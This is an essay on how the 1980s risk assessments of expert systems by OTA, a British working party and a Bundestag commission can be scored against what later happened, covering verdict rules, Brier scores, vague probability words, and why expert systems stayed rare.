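# Scoring the Predictions of 1980s Expert-System Risk Assessments Against What Happened

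## Expert systems and the bodies that assessed their risks

An expert system is a computer program that applies rules and facts drawn from human specialists to give advice or make decisions on a narrow problem, such as choosing an antibiotic or finding the fault in an engine. In the 1980s, expert systems were the best-known product of artificial intelligence research. British and German authors often used the term "knowledge-based system," usually with the same meaning.

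Public bodies and charities in the United States, Britain and West Germany studied expert systems while they were still new. They warned that it would be unclear who had to pay for bad advice, that machines would act without a human decision, and that trading programs would drive markets. Such a study, usually written for a parliament or the public, is called a technology assessment. It is an attempt to work out what a new technology may do to society before most of the effects have appeared. The most recent of these warnings are now 36 years old, which is old enough to compare them with what happened.

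### How an expert system works

*Expertensysteme und Beschäftigung* (Dostal 1993), a German study of expert systems and employment, divides an expert system into five parts. The knowledge base holds facts about the field and rules for drawing conclusions from them, some of which may be vague or incomplete. The inference engine applies the rules to the case and determines the order of the steps. The dialogue part presents questions to the user and accepts the answers. The explanation part shows how the program reached its result. The fifth part helps people add knowledge, for instance by checking that a new entry is consistent with the existing ones.

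The rules usually have the form "if this, then that". Take an invented case, in which a water company wants a program to advise on faulty pumps and its best mechanic supplies three rules:

1. If the motor is running and the outlet pressure is low, then the pump is moving too little water.
2. If the pump is moving too little water and the filter is more than six months old, then the filter is probably blocked.
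3. If the filter is probably blocked, then advise the user to stop the pump and change the filter.

A user reports a running motor and low pressure. Both conditions of rule 1 hold, so the inference engine adds to the case the fact that the pump is moving too little water. That fact meets one of the two conditions of rule 2. The other concerns the age of the filter, which nobody has entered, so the dialogue part prompts the user for it. The user types "eight months". The engine then uses rule 2 to infer that the filter is blocked, and rule 3 to turn this into advice. To see why, the user can call up the explanation part, which lists the three rules in order with the answers that triggered each one. Larger systems had hundreds or thousands of rules, and many worked backwards, starting from a suspected fault and searching for facts that would support it.

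The program does not understand pumps. If air is leaking into the intake pipe, and the mechanic forgot to mention that possibility, the three rules still lead the program to recommend a new filter. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency of the US Congress, saw this as the major weakness of such rules. Its *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* (1985) pointed out that the builders must state a fixed rule for every condition the program will meet.

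A British working party later listed five ways a system can fail. *Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989) paraphrases the list, which the pump example can illustrate. The stored facts may be wrong, for example if filters really last only three months. The rules may be unreliable. The user may mean something different by "low" pressure than the mechanic did. An unexpected input may cause the program to go wrong. Finally, the people affected by the advice may not share the values behind it, as when the rules put a cheap repair ahead of an uninterrupted water supply.

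Much of the labour went into getting the rules out of the specialist. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist at length, often uncovering rules the specialist had followed but never put into words, and then coded them for the computer. In *Rechtsprobleme von Expertensystemen*, a survey of the legal problems, Goebel, Scheller and Schmalz (1992) cite a minimum of five person-years per system even in the best conditions. Developers could save effort by buying a "shell", roughly an expert system without its specialist knowledge, and filling it with knowledge of a new field. One such shell came from MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to recommend treatment for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN did well in evaluation but failed in practice because its field was so narrow. Goebel and colleagues also describe XCON, which the computer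 maker DEC used to configure its machines to customers' orders, and PROSPECTOR, which searched for mineral deposits.

The line between expert systems and ordinary software was never sharp, and Goebel and colleagues thought it was hardly clearer when they wrote than it had been at the start. Dostal notes that people also applied the label "knowledge-based" to programs that only stored and looked up information, with no serious inference engine and no explanation component. Any count of expert systems, or claim about what they did, depends on where the person making it drew the line.

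### Why governments took notice

In October 1981 Japan invited about ninety foreign scientists to a conference in Tokyo and announced its Fifth Generation project to develop computers that could draw inferences, learn and deal with ordinary language. Japan asked other countries to take part, but according to Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, they had Japan's lead in consumer electronics in mind and preferred to start their own programmes.

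In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched Strategic Computing in 1983 with military uses in mind, and planned to spend $600 million on it over five years. OTA expected this to roughly quadruple annual federal spending on artificial intelligence and related hardware. Britain had the Alvey Programme for research in information technology, including knowledge-based systems. It planned to spend about $100 million on software engineering from 1984 to 1989, a fifth of its total.

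OTA's staff were less enthusiastic. In *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, they wrote that people often exaggerated what artificial intelligence could do, that the field had already been through several waves of optimism and disappointment, and that the technology then on sale was useful for only a limited range of tasks. They described the planned defence applications as "far beyond the capabilities of any present systems" and asked whether expensive failures might discredit the whole field.

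### The assessors

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms. Members had complained for a decade that they depended on the executive branch for technical advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a board drawn from both parties and both chambers supervised the agency, an outside council advised it, and it produced about 750 publications before Congress ended its funding in 1995. By OTA's own account, the chairmen of standing committees, among others, requested its studies. Admirers found the results balanced and authoritative, while critics said that some reports were biased and that the agency worked too slowly for legislation.

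OTA based its study of artificial intelligence on published work, personal enquiries and a workshop of specialists in October 1983. The participants included Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ronald Ohlander, a programme manager at DARPA, so OTA learned about Strategic Computing partly from the people running it. However, Marvin Denicoff told the workshop that current research was primitive compared with the problems an unmanned vehicle would face in combat.

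Britain's assessor, the Council for Science and Society, was much smaller. It was a charity that studied the social effects of science and technology, and it looked for subjects that would matter later but had not yet caused serious public debate. Its working party on knowledge-based systems, under the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, included both active researchers in artificial intelligence and lay people. The resulting book, *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1989), by Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues, has nine authors and makes thirteen recommendations in 76 pages.

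Richard Thomas, Jim Hawkins and John Nicholls reviewed the book in *Book reviews* (Ravetz, Neale and colleagues, 1990), and much of what can be quoted from it comes second-hand, through them and Tebbutt. After a chapter on how expert systems work, the working party surveyed five fields (finance, law, education, the military and health), weighed benefits against dangers, and ended with proposals on regulation and a code of conduct for the systems' builders. Hawkins, who worked in industry, objected that the working party had looked almost entirely at "public" systems, which any citizen might meet in a clinic or a court. He expected "private" systems inside firms to outnumber them many times over. Nicholls found the warnings useful but some of the recommendations too vague or impractical to adopt.

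In West Germany, a commission of inquiry (Enquete-Kommission) made up of members of parliament and outside experts did this work. The Bundestag had been arguing since 1973 about whether to have its own assessment office, often with OTA as the model. According to Paschen, Petermann and colleagues' 2005 history of the office that was eventually created, a first commission began in 1985 and proposed a unit of about thirty staff. Business associations objected, the governing parties blocked the plan, and some critics of technology dismissed assessment as a lubricant for technical progress. In November 1987 the Bundestag voted unanimously for a second commission to answer the objections and make its own proposals.

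This second commission also carried out assessments, including one of expert systems. It heard twelve experts from several disciplines on liability and responsibility. At another hearing, employers and employees disagreed about how the systems would affect workers' rights to a say in company decisions. One difficulty was that a system might change completely in use after both sides had agreed to it. The report appeared as parliamentary paper (Drucksache) 11/7990, dated 18 August 1990, and as a 101-page book, the Enquete-Kommission des Deutschen Bundestages' *Chancen und Risiken des Einsatzes von Expertensystemen in Produktion und Medizin* (1990), or "opportunities and risks of using expert systems in production and medicine". Goebel and colleagues summarise its legal part from drafts, so their account is also second-hand. They found that it raised questions of liability, legal protection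 and data protection without going far into any of them. They did not find this surprising, since hardly any expert systems were in regular operation in the Federal Republic.

Because experience with expert systems was scarce, the many German assessments could hardly draw on concrete cases, as Frederichs and Rader (1993) observe in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Härtetest der kommerziellen Praxis*. Burkart Lutz and Manfred Moldaschl therefore invented cases for *Expertensysteme und industrielle Facharbeit* (1989), a study of skilled factory work that the commission ordered. They assumed that firms would use expert systems to continue whatever rationalisation policy they already had, and that firms would tend to overrate the systems out of enthusiasm, pressure to innovate and a poor grasp of what skilled workers know. From these assumptions they constructed four imaginary examples to show how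 a firm could unintentionally harm both its workers and itself.

An obvious objection to this way of working is that the consequences are idle speculation if the conditions do not exist. Michael Rader and Bernd Wingert, who edited the legal survey by Goebel and colleagues, replied that this argument would prevent anyone from discussing a technology's consequences until they had occurred, which would end technology assessment. They accepted that an assessor must still choose a plausible level of performance and not simply adopt the promises of developers and vendors. Their reply is a sound defence of asking early, but the imagined conditions may never arrive, and even a well-reasoned warning based on them would then go untested.

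A fourth body, the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour questions, ran a project on expert systems from 1986 to 1989.

The main reports behind the warnings are these:

| Report | Body | Year | Subject | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* | OTA, for the US Congress | 1985 | Artificial intelligence, as one of four research fields | Literature, enquiries, specialist workshop |
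| Sherman and colleagues | Council for Science and Society | 1989 | Finance, law, education, the military, health | Mixed working party; survey of fields |
| *Expertensysteme und industrielle Facharbeit* | Study for the Bundestag commission | 1989 | Skilled work in manufacturing | Two assumptions, four imaginary cases |
| Enquete-Kommission des Deutschen Bundestages | Bundestag commission of inquiry | 1990 | Production and medicine | Hearings, working group, commissioned studies |

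### Believer, social critic and disbeliever

The British working party organised its discussion of benefits and dangers around three attitudes. Believers expect intelligent systems to change society deeply and for the better, improving justice, education and work. Social critics accept that the systems may succeed technically, but expect them to harm society and strengthen those who already hold power. Disbelievers think many of the goals are out of reach, partly because human knowledge and behaviour are hard to put into formal rules.

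These definitions come from *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* (Tebbutt, 1988), a magazine column whose date is a guess. Tebbutt adds that OTA had "apparently" identified the three attitudes among researchers, and the attribution rests on that remark alone. OTA's 1985 account of artificial intelligence covers the field's history, funding, techniques and products without using the three labels, and neither Thomas nor Hawkins mentions OTA in connection with them. The scheme may still have come from another OTA publication, but this is unconfirmed.

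Hawkins describes the working party as putting on different "hats". As believers, they praised systems that would filter and deliver information. As social critics, they warned of people who accept a program's advice uncritically, of threats to civil liberties, and of military systems that decide on their own. The social critic's warnings therefore describe dangers that the working party wanted readers to consider, but did not necessarily expect. According to Hawkins, the disbeliever "gets short shrift", because the working party plainly believed that the technology worked. Thomas regretted this too, since more attention to the disbelievers' views would have helped to show where the systems should not be used. Because those views get so little space, the book's warnings mostly assume technical success.

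The authors set out, as Tebbutt reports, to be calm and to present the potential for good alongside the potential for harm. They liked the idea of a system that assists a human expert and leaves that person responsible. In their conclusions, which Thomas quotes, they said they were "pleasantly surprised" to have found "few dangerous or undesirable applications". Thomas thought this fair given the limited knowledge of the day, but he would have liked them to rule out safety-critical uses. He added that perhaps only time would tell, as it had with asbestos and high-rise flats.

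## How an old warning can be scored

Most warnings from the 1980s are single sentences inside a longer argument, with no date, probability or measure of how bad the harm would be. To compare such a sentence with later events, a scorer must turn it into a claim, which is a statement with a single outcome that somebody can check. The score depends heavily on how the scorer does this, so every warning has to go through the same steps.

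### From a sentence to a verdict

1. Copy out the sentence and note its date. If it comes from a review, keep the original authors' words apart from the reviewer's.
2. Separate forecasts from recommendations, and keep the forecasts.
3. Split each forecast into its premise (the condition it depends on), its mechanism (how the harm comes about) and its outcome (the harm itself).
4. Add any date or scale that the source gives.
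5. Assign one of five verdicts, once as things stood at the end of 2000 and once as they stand in December 2026.

Forecasts and recommendations are easy to confuse, but only a forecast can come true. Tebbutt reports that the British working party wanted a law to ensure that publicly available expert systems misled nobody about their nature. This recommendation probably rests on a forecast that people would otherwise mistake what they were dealing with, but the scorer should count that forecast only if the working party stated it.

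The premise matters because many warnings apply only under a condition. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted predictions about artificial intelligence into types in 2012, cite the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that a human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Until someone builds such a machine, nobody can check whether Hanson was right about jobs.

The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), volunteers judged 172 predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made about 2009. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the statement about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true, so Kurzweil got one of two right, even though the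 passage would be wrong if scored as a single forecast. A scorer should therefore not count a remark that only limits a forecast as a separate prediction.

Dates are harder to score. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, describe a rule from an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, who accepted an event if it missed the forecast year by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon. A forecast made in 1985 for 1995 would then be right if the event came between 1992 and 1998. An undated warning has no time horizon, so the procedure uses two fixed dates, the end of 2000, which is ten years after the last of the assessments, and December 2026, which is 26 years later. Waiting favours the forecaster, because an undated warning can always still come true. If a claim has its own date, that date replaces the end of 2000.

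| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Came true as described | The premise held and the harm followed in the way described, by the end of 2000 or the claim's own date |
| Came true later or through another technology | The harm came about in the way described, but after that date or through a different kind of program |
| Did not come true | The premise held, but the harm had not occurred by the scoring date |
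| Untested because the premise was never met | The condition had not arisen by the scoring date, and no other technology had brought about the same harm |
| Too vague to score | Reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, and nothing in the source favours one of them |

All five verdicts are based on the warnings with their hedges removed. Kott and Perconti did the same. Where a source said that a technology might possibly appear by 2020 if research went well, they scored the statement that it would appear. This makes a claim checkable but discards the caution. An author who wrote that something "may" happen was not necessarily wrong if it did not, so "did not come true" means only that the harm did not occur.

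### A worked example

Tebbutt asks readers to imagine that all the trading computers suddenly issue sell orders and none issues a buy order. In that case, according to the 1989 British book, "the entire market would sink like a rock". Only the quoted words are certainly the working party's.

Taken literally, the warning is close to a truism, because prices will fall if every program sells and none buys. Its substance lies in the suggestion that this could really happen once computers trade with each other and no person steps in. It therefore makes a difference where the scorer puts the simultaneous selling. If it is the premise, then a world full of trading programs that never all sell together leaves the warning untested for ever. If it is the mechanism, the same world counts against the warning. The second reading is better, since it gives the warning a chance to fail:

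- **Premise:** programs that trade without human approval are common enough to move the market.
- **Mechanism:** many of them sell at the same time, and too few buy.
- **Outcome:** the market as a whole falls sharply.

"Many" and "too few" replace "all" and "none" because a single program buying a single share would otherwise refute the claim.

The prediction also needs a date and a scale, and the quoted words give neither. In the other column, Tebbutt writes that such a crash would dwarf the one of October 1987, when US share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. That would set a clear threshold, but the comparison may be Tebbutt's and not the book's. The 1987 crash also complicates the dating. Richard Thomas, one of the reviewers in Ravetz and colleagues, thought the working party had probably written its finance chapter before the crash. If so, the working party might have claimed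 the crash as a success. But the crash was already well known when the book came out, so only later falls can count.

Whether a warning of a market fall is scored as correct can depend on how large and how long the fall must be to count. In one hypothetical episode, trading programs selling together push the market down 8 per cent in twenty minutes, and it recovers within the hour. In another, they push it down 12 per cent in a day, and it stays down for a month.

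| Fall required | 8 per cent, regained within the hour | 12 per cent, lasting a month |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 per cent at any moment | Came true | Came true |
| At least 10 per cent when trading closes | Did not come true | Came true |
| Larger than October 1987 | Did not come true | Did not come true |

The comparison to a rock suggests that the fall must be fast, and because a rock does not come back up, it counts against an episode that was over in an hour. "The entire market" rules out a collapse in a handful of shares. The wording doesn't give a percentage, but the warning can still be scored if the real falls pass every reasonable threshold, or none.

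The verdict also depends on the year of the fall. If the month-long fall happened in 1995, a scorer who required 10 per cent would write "came true as described" both at the end of 2000 and in 2026. If it happened in 2012, the same scorer would write "did not come true" at the end of 2000 and "came true later" in 2026. If the programs responsible contained no rules or facts taken from human traders, they were not expert systems, and the harm came through another technology.

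### Why the verdicts do not add up to a Brier score

Forecasters who state probabilities can use a more exact measure. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts, and its usual form today is

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an assessor gave three warnings probabilities of 90, 60 and 20 per cent, and only the first came true. The squared errors are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. They add up to 0.41, so the score is about 0.14. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who always answers "50 per cent" gets 0.25. (Brier's original version also adds the error for the event not happening, which doubles all these figures.)

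The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who could not tell which occasions would be rainy would score 0.21 by giving a 30 per cent chance of rain every time, but 0.30 by ruling out rain every time.

The 1980s assessments give no probability p to put into the formula. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most old long-range forecasts also lack probabilities, and explained that calibration cannot be judged without them. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50 per cent sure of each one, but overconfident if they were 90 per cent sure. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tested whether an AI model could score Isaac Asimov's old predictions. Spicer calls the Brier score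 inappropriate for them, though cruder judgements of right and wrong can still be informative.

A scorer could try to supply the missing numbers by translating words such as "may" and "could" into percentages. In an online quiz for *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026), more than 5,000 people, mostly British and American, gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026) calculated the spread of their answers in *Tidy Tuesday*. "Could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" all had a median of 40 per cent, but the middle 80 per cent of answers ran from 15 to 60 for "could" and "might", and from 20 to 60 for "may". Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that people split almost evenly when asked directly whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely.

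In the formula, this spread affects the score more than anything else does. If a warning that used "could" came true, its squared error is 0.72 for a reader who takes the word to mean 15 per cent, and 0.16 for one who takes it to mean 60. Professional analysts are no more consistent. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, retells how Sherman Kent, who helped to run the US Office of National Estimates, asked its board members what chance of an attack they understood by "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

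Writers also use "possible" and "can" for outcomes that are less likely than readers take them to be. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, describe an earlier experiment on sea-level rise in which participants saw how often each outcome occurred and chose one that it was "possible" to expect. They picked a rise of 45 cm, which had a frequency of 10 per cent, but then put its chance at 50 per cent. Similarly, Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that people say a laptop battery "can" last 3.5 hours when that is the longest any battery lasts, yet take such statements to describe something probable.

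An assessor who wrote "could" may have meant a worst case with a 5 per cent chance. If the scorer enters 50 per cent and the harm never comes, the squared error is 0.25 instead of 0.0025, a hundred times too large. The comparison with the battery study is imperfect, because its participants chose from figures they were shown and the assessors of the 1980s had no such figures. But the error may well be worse for warnings than for batteries, since people tend to read a higher probability into the same word when the outcome is more serious. Giving each word an official numerical meaning would not necessarily have solved the problem. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that readers often ignore such definitions.

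Without probabilities, the verdicts can show how often the predicted harms occurred, but not calibration, which is how closely the assessors' confidence matched how often they were right.

### Threats to a fair score

Knowing what happened tends to affect how a scorer reads an unclear sentence. When Kurzweil graded his own predictions, he counted 127 of 147 as correct. According to *Kurzweil's predictions*, a critique of that grading, he resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour, possibly because of hindsight. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, which used a somewhat different list of predictions, nine volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true, and a separate group of volunteers rated only 30 per cent that way.

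The best remedy is to set the scoring rules before looking at the evidence and have several people apply them independently. Muehlhauser commissioned a study whose plan was publicly registered in advance, though the researchers used a slightly different set of documents than planned. Kott and Perconti had four to ten senior scientists judge each forecast independently, and settled disagreements by giving more weight to those who knew the field best.

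The 1980s warnings are all scored with the same labels and dates, but whoever chose them already knew what happened in the following decades, and no second person has scored the claims. An AI model would be a cheap substitute for a second scorer. In Spicer's trial, a model gave the same score as human graders to seven of ten matched predictions. However, Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to the human ones, and a model trained on recent text has information about the outcomes, just as a person does.

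A second scorer can also catch plain mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala concluded from a set of AI forecasts that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. A scorer working alone should at least state the threshold and evidence behind each verdict, so that readers can redo the scoring.

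Scoring only memorable claims also distorts the result, because people remember the forecasts that proved brilliant or absurd. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, tried to avoid this by choosing three science fiction writers who were not famous simply for having been right. The researchers then scored every prediction they found in a large share of the writers' nonfiction. Doing the same here would mean scoring every forecast in every assessment. That is impossible for claims that come second-hand, as most of the British book's do, because reviewers had already picked out what struck them. For example, a column for computer dealers was likely to feature the claims about missiles and market crashes.

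Even a complete list of predictions can make forecasters look more skilled than they were if it is full of safe ones. Muehlhauser would compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a continuation of the existing trend. Nobody seems to have polled the public about these warnings in the 1980s, so the poll baseline is not available for them.

When a forecast is vague, a scorer may be tempted to choose whichever meaning fits. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, the decade in which this came true could depend on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. A scorer can avoid this problem by testing each reasonable reading and giving a firm verdict only if they all lead to the same result or the source supports one of them.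 Kott and Perconti left out such statements, but keeping them under their own label is more informative because it shows how much of an assessment nobody could have checked.

Some warnings prevent the harm they describe. The Science Council of Canada, introducing Cordell's *The Uneasy Eighties* (1985), summarised an earlier report that had called for immediate planning and described job loss, social disruption and alienation as the results of inaction. If a government takes that advice and the jobs survive, the warning looks like a false alarm even though it may have worked. The proper verdict is "untested", because the prediction was conditional on inaction. But any failed warning could be excused this way, so a scorer should accept the excuse only with evidence that a specific law, rule or cancelled project came after the warning and blocked the mechanism it described, and preferably with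 a sign that the people responsible knew of the warning. A comparison with a similar country that ignored the warning would be stronger evidence, but it is seldom available, so the verdicts on the 1980s warnings have to rely on documents.

Finally, the harm may arrive through a technology that the assessors never considered. Suppose they warned that doctors would follow an expert system's wrong diagnosis, and decades later doctors follow a wrong diagnosis from a program that learned from examples. The doctors' misplaced trust is the same, so the warning deserves some credit, under the second verdict in the table. It would get none for a misdiagnosis caused by a computer losing a patient's file, because nobody trusted any advice. The scorer should also name the other technology each time, because a predicted harm could come true without the assessors having foreseen anything particular to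 expert systems. According to Jim Hawkins's review in Ravetz and colleagues, the British book observed that expert systems shared many of their risks, such as the threat to privacy, with computers in general.

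## Whether expert systems spread as expected

Nearly every 1980s warning about expert systems assumed that they would come into wide use. If only a handful of hospitals and factories ever ran one, few patients could get a wrong diagnosis from a program and few specialists could lose work to one. The assumption was itself a forecast, and market researchers put dollar figures on it, so it makes sense to score it before any of the predicted harms.

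"Wide use" needs a threshold. A loose one would require only that some organisations rely on expert systems in their daily work, and a few already did by 1983. Because the warnings concerned patients, citizens and whole occupations, a fairer threshold is that most people working in medicine, manufacturing or finance use such a program.

### The forecasts

OTA's *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* cited figures from two market forecasters, International Resource Development and DM Data. INPUT, a research firm that advised software companies, published a third forecast, *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985).

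| Forecaster | Market | Starting point | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development and DM Data | All AI products, including machine vision | $66–75 million in 1983 | $2.5–8.5 billion by the early 1990s |
| INPUT | AI software and services | $65 million in 1984 | $885 million in 1990 |
| INPUT | Expert-system applications alone | $55 million in 1985 | $455 million in 1990 |

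These forecasts are closer together than they look. INPUT expected the whole market to grow by 50 per cent a year. Three more years at that rate would have taken it from $885 million to about $3.0 billion in 1993, near the bottom of the other range. But the agreement is weak evidence, because nobody had a long sales record to work from. INPUT had interviewed vendors, who had strong reasons to be hopeful, and OTA noted that many experts would dispute the very broad definition of AI behind the 1983 figures.

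More than half of INPUT's forecast total for 1990, $496 million, was for professional services, which meant paying people to fit the programs to each customer. INPUT expected the fastest growth, 63 per cent a year, in "generators", tools such as shells.

INPUT also saw obstacles to the market's growth. Customers were confused about what artificial intelligence was. The software could cost $80,000, and the single-user workstation to run it another $30,000. Knowledge engineers were scarce, and INPUT warned that without them expert systems "may come to a grinding halt."

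OTA was more cautious about what the programs could do. It reprinted a list of ten representative expert systems from a 1983 article in *Science*, and only four of them were in routine use. Six of the ten were medical. The two medical programs in routine use interpreted test results, one for lung function and one for proteins in a sample. The other four medical programs, including MYCIN, came closer to taking over a doctor's judgement because they advised on diagnosis or treatment, and none of them was in routine use.

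### What the Karlsruhe researchers found

Frederichs and Rader, at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, originally wanted to study how expert systems were used at work, but gave up the plan because there was hardly any such use to study. Many of the users they did find still regarded their system as an experiment. The companies that built the systems were surprisingly optimistic and happy to talk, so Frederichs and Rader decided to interview them to find out the reasons for their optimism.

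In 1989 and 1990 the researchers interviewed 16 people at 12 sites: nine software and consulting firms, two university groups and a two-person team inside a company. They picked the firms from an industry directory, partly based on which ones they could visit on the same trip. Each interview lasted about two hours and followed a project from the customer's reasons for ordering a system to the results. The researchers did not record the interviews, so that people would speak freely, and wrote up their notes together straight afterwards.

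They did not inspect any of the programs, and they warned that people trying to build a market tend to describe it favourably. This bias makes the firms' thin record more convincing. Only three of the firms had carried out ten or more projects. The rest had done between one and four, and few of those projects had produced anything ready for use.

Hardly anyone knew how well the finished systems worked. None of the developers systematically asked customers about their experience, and customers rarely measured the benefits. The interviewees could name only three evaluations, all favourable. In one, the program did almost as well as the customer's own specialists, and in some areas better. In another, the developer calculated a short payback period without the customer's help. The third found large time savings and appeared repeatedly in the trade press and at conferences, which Frederichs and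 Rader took as a sign that such evaluations were rare.

Others also had trouble finding working systems. Peter Mertens and colleagues compiled collections of business applications in 1988 and 1990. Dostal quotes their conclusion that the number of systems running in the German-speaking countries was still disappointing, even allowing for those they had missed. But they also saw a steep rise, and many firms planned to put their prototypes to use soon. A reader in 1990 could reasonably have expected wide use within a few years. In 1993, however, Dostal still compared the systems to delicate greenhouse plants.

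The true number is uncertain because firms had reasons to keep quiet. Publicizing a working system might reveal company secrets, and Frederichs and Rader thought some managers were embarrassed to have spent money on something that did not look serious. A firm that had built a system with its own staff could also hide a failure, and perhaps be glad to see a competitor repeat it.

Eight of the 14 industrial systems in a University of Dortmund study had failed, according to an interim report cited by Frederichs and Rader. The failures included all five systems for diagnosing technical faults, although one developer in the Karlsruhe survey had described the technology in this field as fairly mature. Frederichs and Rader also cite an American survey of ordinary software, in which 75 per cent of all system developments were never finished or never used. The two figures do not measure quite the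 same thing, but they suggest that a high failure rate cannot by itself explain why expert systems stayed rare, since ordinary software spread despite having one.

The forecast of wide use therefore gets the verdict "did not come true" as of the end of 2000. The evidence is mostly German and ends in 1993, so the verdict depends on the assumption that no revival followed in the next seven years.

The dollar forecasts are harder to score. Frederichs and Rader state that the predicted market success did not come, but most of the firms they visited also sold other things, so their accounts did not show how large the AI market was. It is therefore unclear by how much sales in 1990 missed INPUT's figure. Two of INPUT's more specific expectations did badly in Germany. Shells and similar tools were losing importance because ready-made tools could not handle the peculiarities of each case. The feared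 shortage of knowledge engineers did not stop the industry either. Courses that retrained unemployed graduates as knowledge engineers closed quietly, and the developers in the survey had little interest in hiring people who had taken them.

### Warnings about systems that did not exist

Frederichs and Rader also criticised the assessors. They wrote that, for lack of real cases, critical studies dealt with "idealised" systems put together from what some developers claimed and imagined. The same topics kept recurring, including unemployed experts and liability for systems that decide on their own, although existing systems gave no grounds for them.

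The charge that the assessments drew on few expert systems in actual use is largely fair. Of the three studies that the second Bundestag commission ordered, only the one on manufacturing contained case studies, and most of its eight cases were pioneering projects meant to show that an expert system could be built at all. The commission left so little time that Lutz and Moldaschl, who were studying skilled factory work at the same time, could not make systematic use of even these cases. A paper for the International Labour Organization openly mentions the difficulty of finding systems in operation.

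In the assessors' defence, Frederichs and Rader cite the sociologist Werner Rammert, who argued that early awareness of a problem can steer a technology onto a more sensible course. They add that assessors who get too far ahead of events lose credibility and, while focused on spectacular visions, may miss duller risks that are just as serious. Neither danger makes the warnings false, but the survey is a reason to score many of them "untested" as of the end of 2000.

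### OTA's doubts as predictions

OTA reported a concern that recent successes and fear of foreign competition were encouraging "irrational expectations", and asked whether expensive failures would follow and cast doubt on the whole field. It did not present either as a firm prediction, but both score well when judged without their hedges, as all the other claims were.

The prediction of irrational expectations came true. Frederichs and Rader found that by the early 1990s widespread scepticism had replaced the earlier enthusiasm, and most of their interviewees did not think AI could meet people's expectations of automated knowledge processing.

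OTA's prediction of expensive failures also came true, though less clearly. OTA had quoted estimates of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for Japan's Fifth Generation project, and had found that American experts agreed it was unlikely to meet all its goals. Dostal confirms that some of the original ideas still had no satisfactory solution by 1993. Developers and sellers had come to dislike the term "expert system" and preferred "knowledge-based system", a more modest term. Public funding for AI research continued, and West Germany had set up new institutes for it. This is consistent with OTA's prediction, which was only of "a casting of doubt", not the end of the field.

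In a third statement, OTA expected gradual advances over the following decade and thought that expert systems would need fundamental breakthroughs to become much more useful. This came true, and it explains what happened to the market better than the dollar forecasts do.

### Why the systems stayed rare

The first difficulty was getting knowledge from specialists. Critics argued that much of a specialist's skill appears only on the job, so even a willing specialist gives an incomplete or misleading account of it in an interview. Yet six of the ten developers who answered a question about this had found the knowledge no harder to get than they expected. Frederichs and Rader attribute this to how the developers had reduced the task. The developers chose the parts of a field that were easiest to reach, and built a model that gave similar answers without copying the specialist's reasoning. One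 interviewee recalled customers who wanted all of a specialist's knowledge preserved, but those projects ended early.

Narrowing the task made a system possible but also less valuable. Two firms reported that reliability fell abruptly at the edges of the field a system covered. Within that field, users might soon stop needing the program. Frederichs and Rader mention systems in the car industry that became unnecessary because users quickly learned what the answer would be, and Mertens and colleagues list the same problem among their reasons for failed projects. None of the developers in the survey had seen this happen, but that is weak evidence against it because they seldom heard from users after delivery.

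Expert systems became harder to maintain as they gained rules to cover more cases. Suppose the water company with the faulty pumps learns about the leaking intake pipe and adds a fourth rule: if the pump is moving too little water and the pipe rattles, then air is getting in. On a pump with a rattling pipe and an old filter, the program now reports a possible leak and still recommends a new filter. Somebody has to decide which explanation comes first, rewrite rule 2, and then check rule 3, which depends on it. Three rules form only three pairs that might interfere, but 2,000 rules, roughly the practical limit when OTA wrote, form almost two million. Most of these pairs don't interact, but the person changing a rule has to know which ones do.

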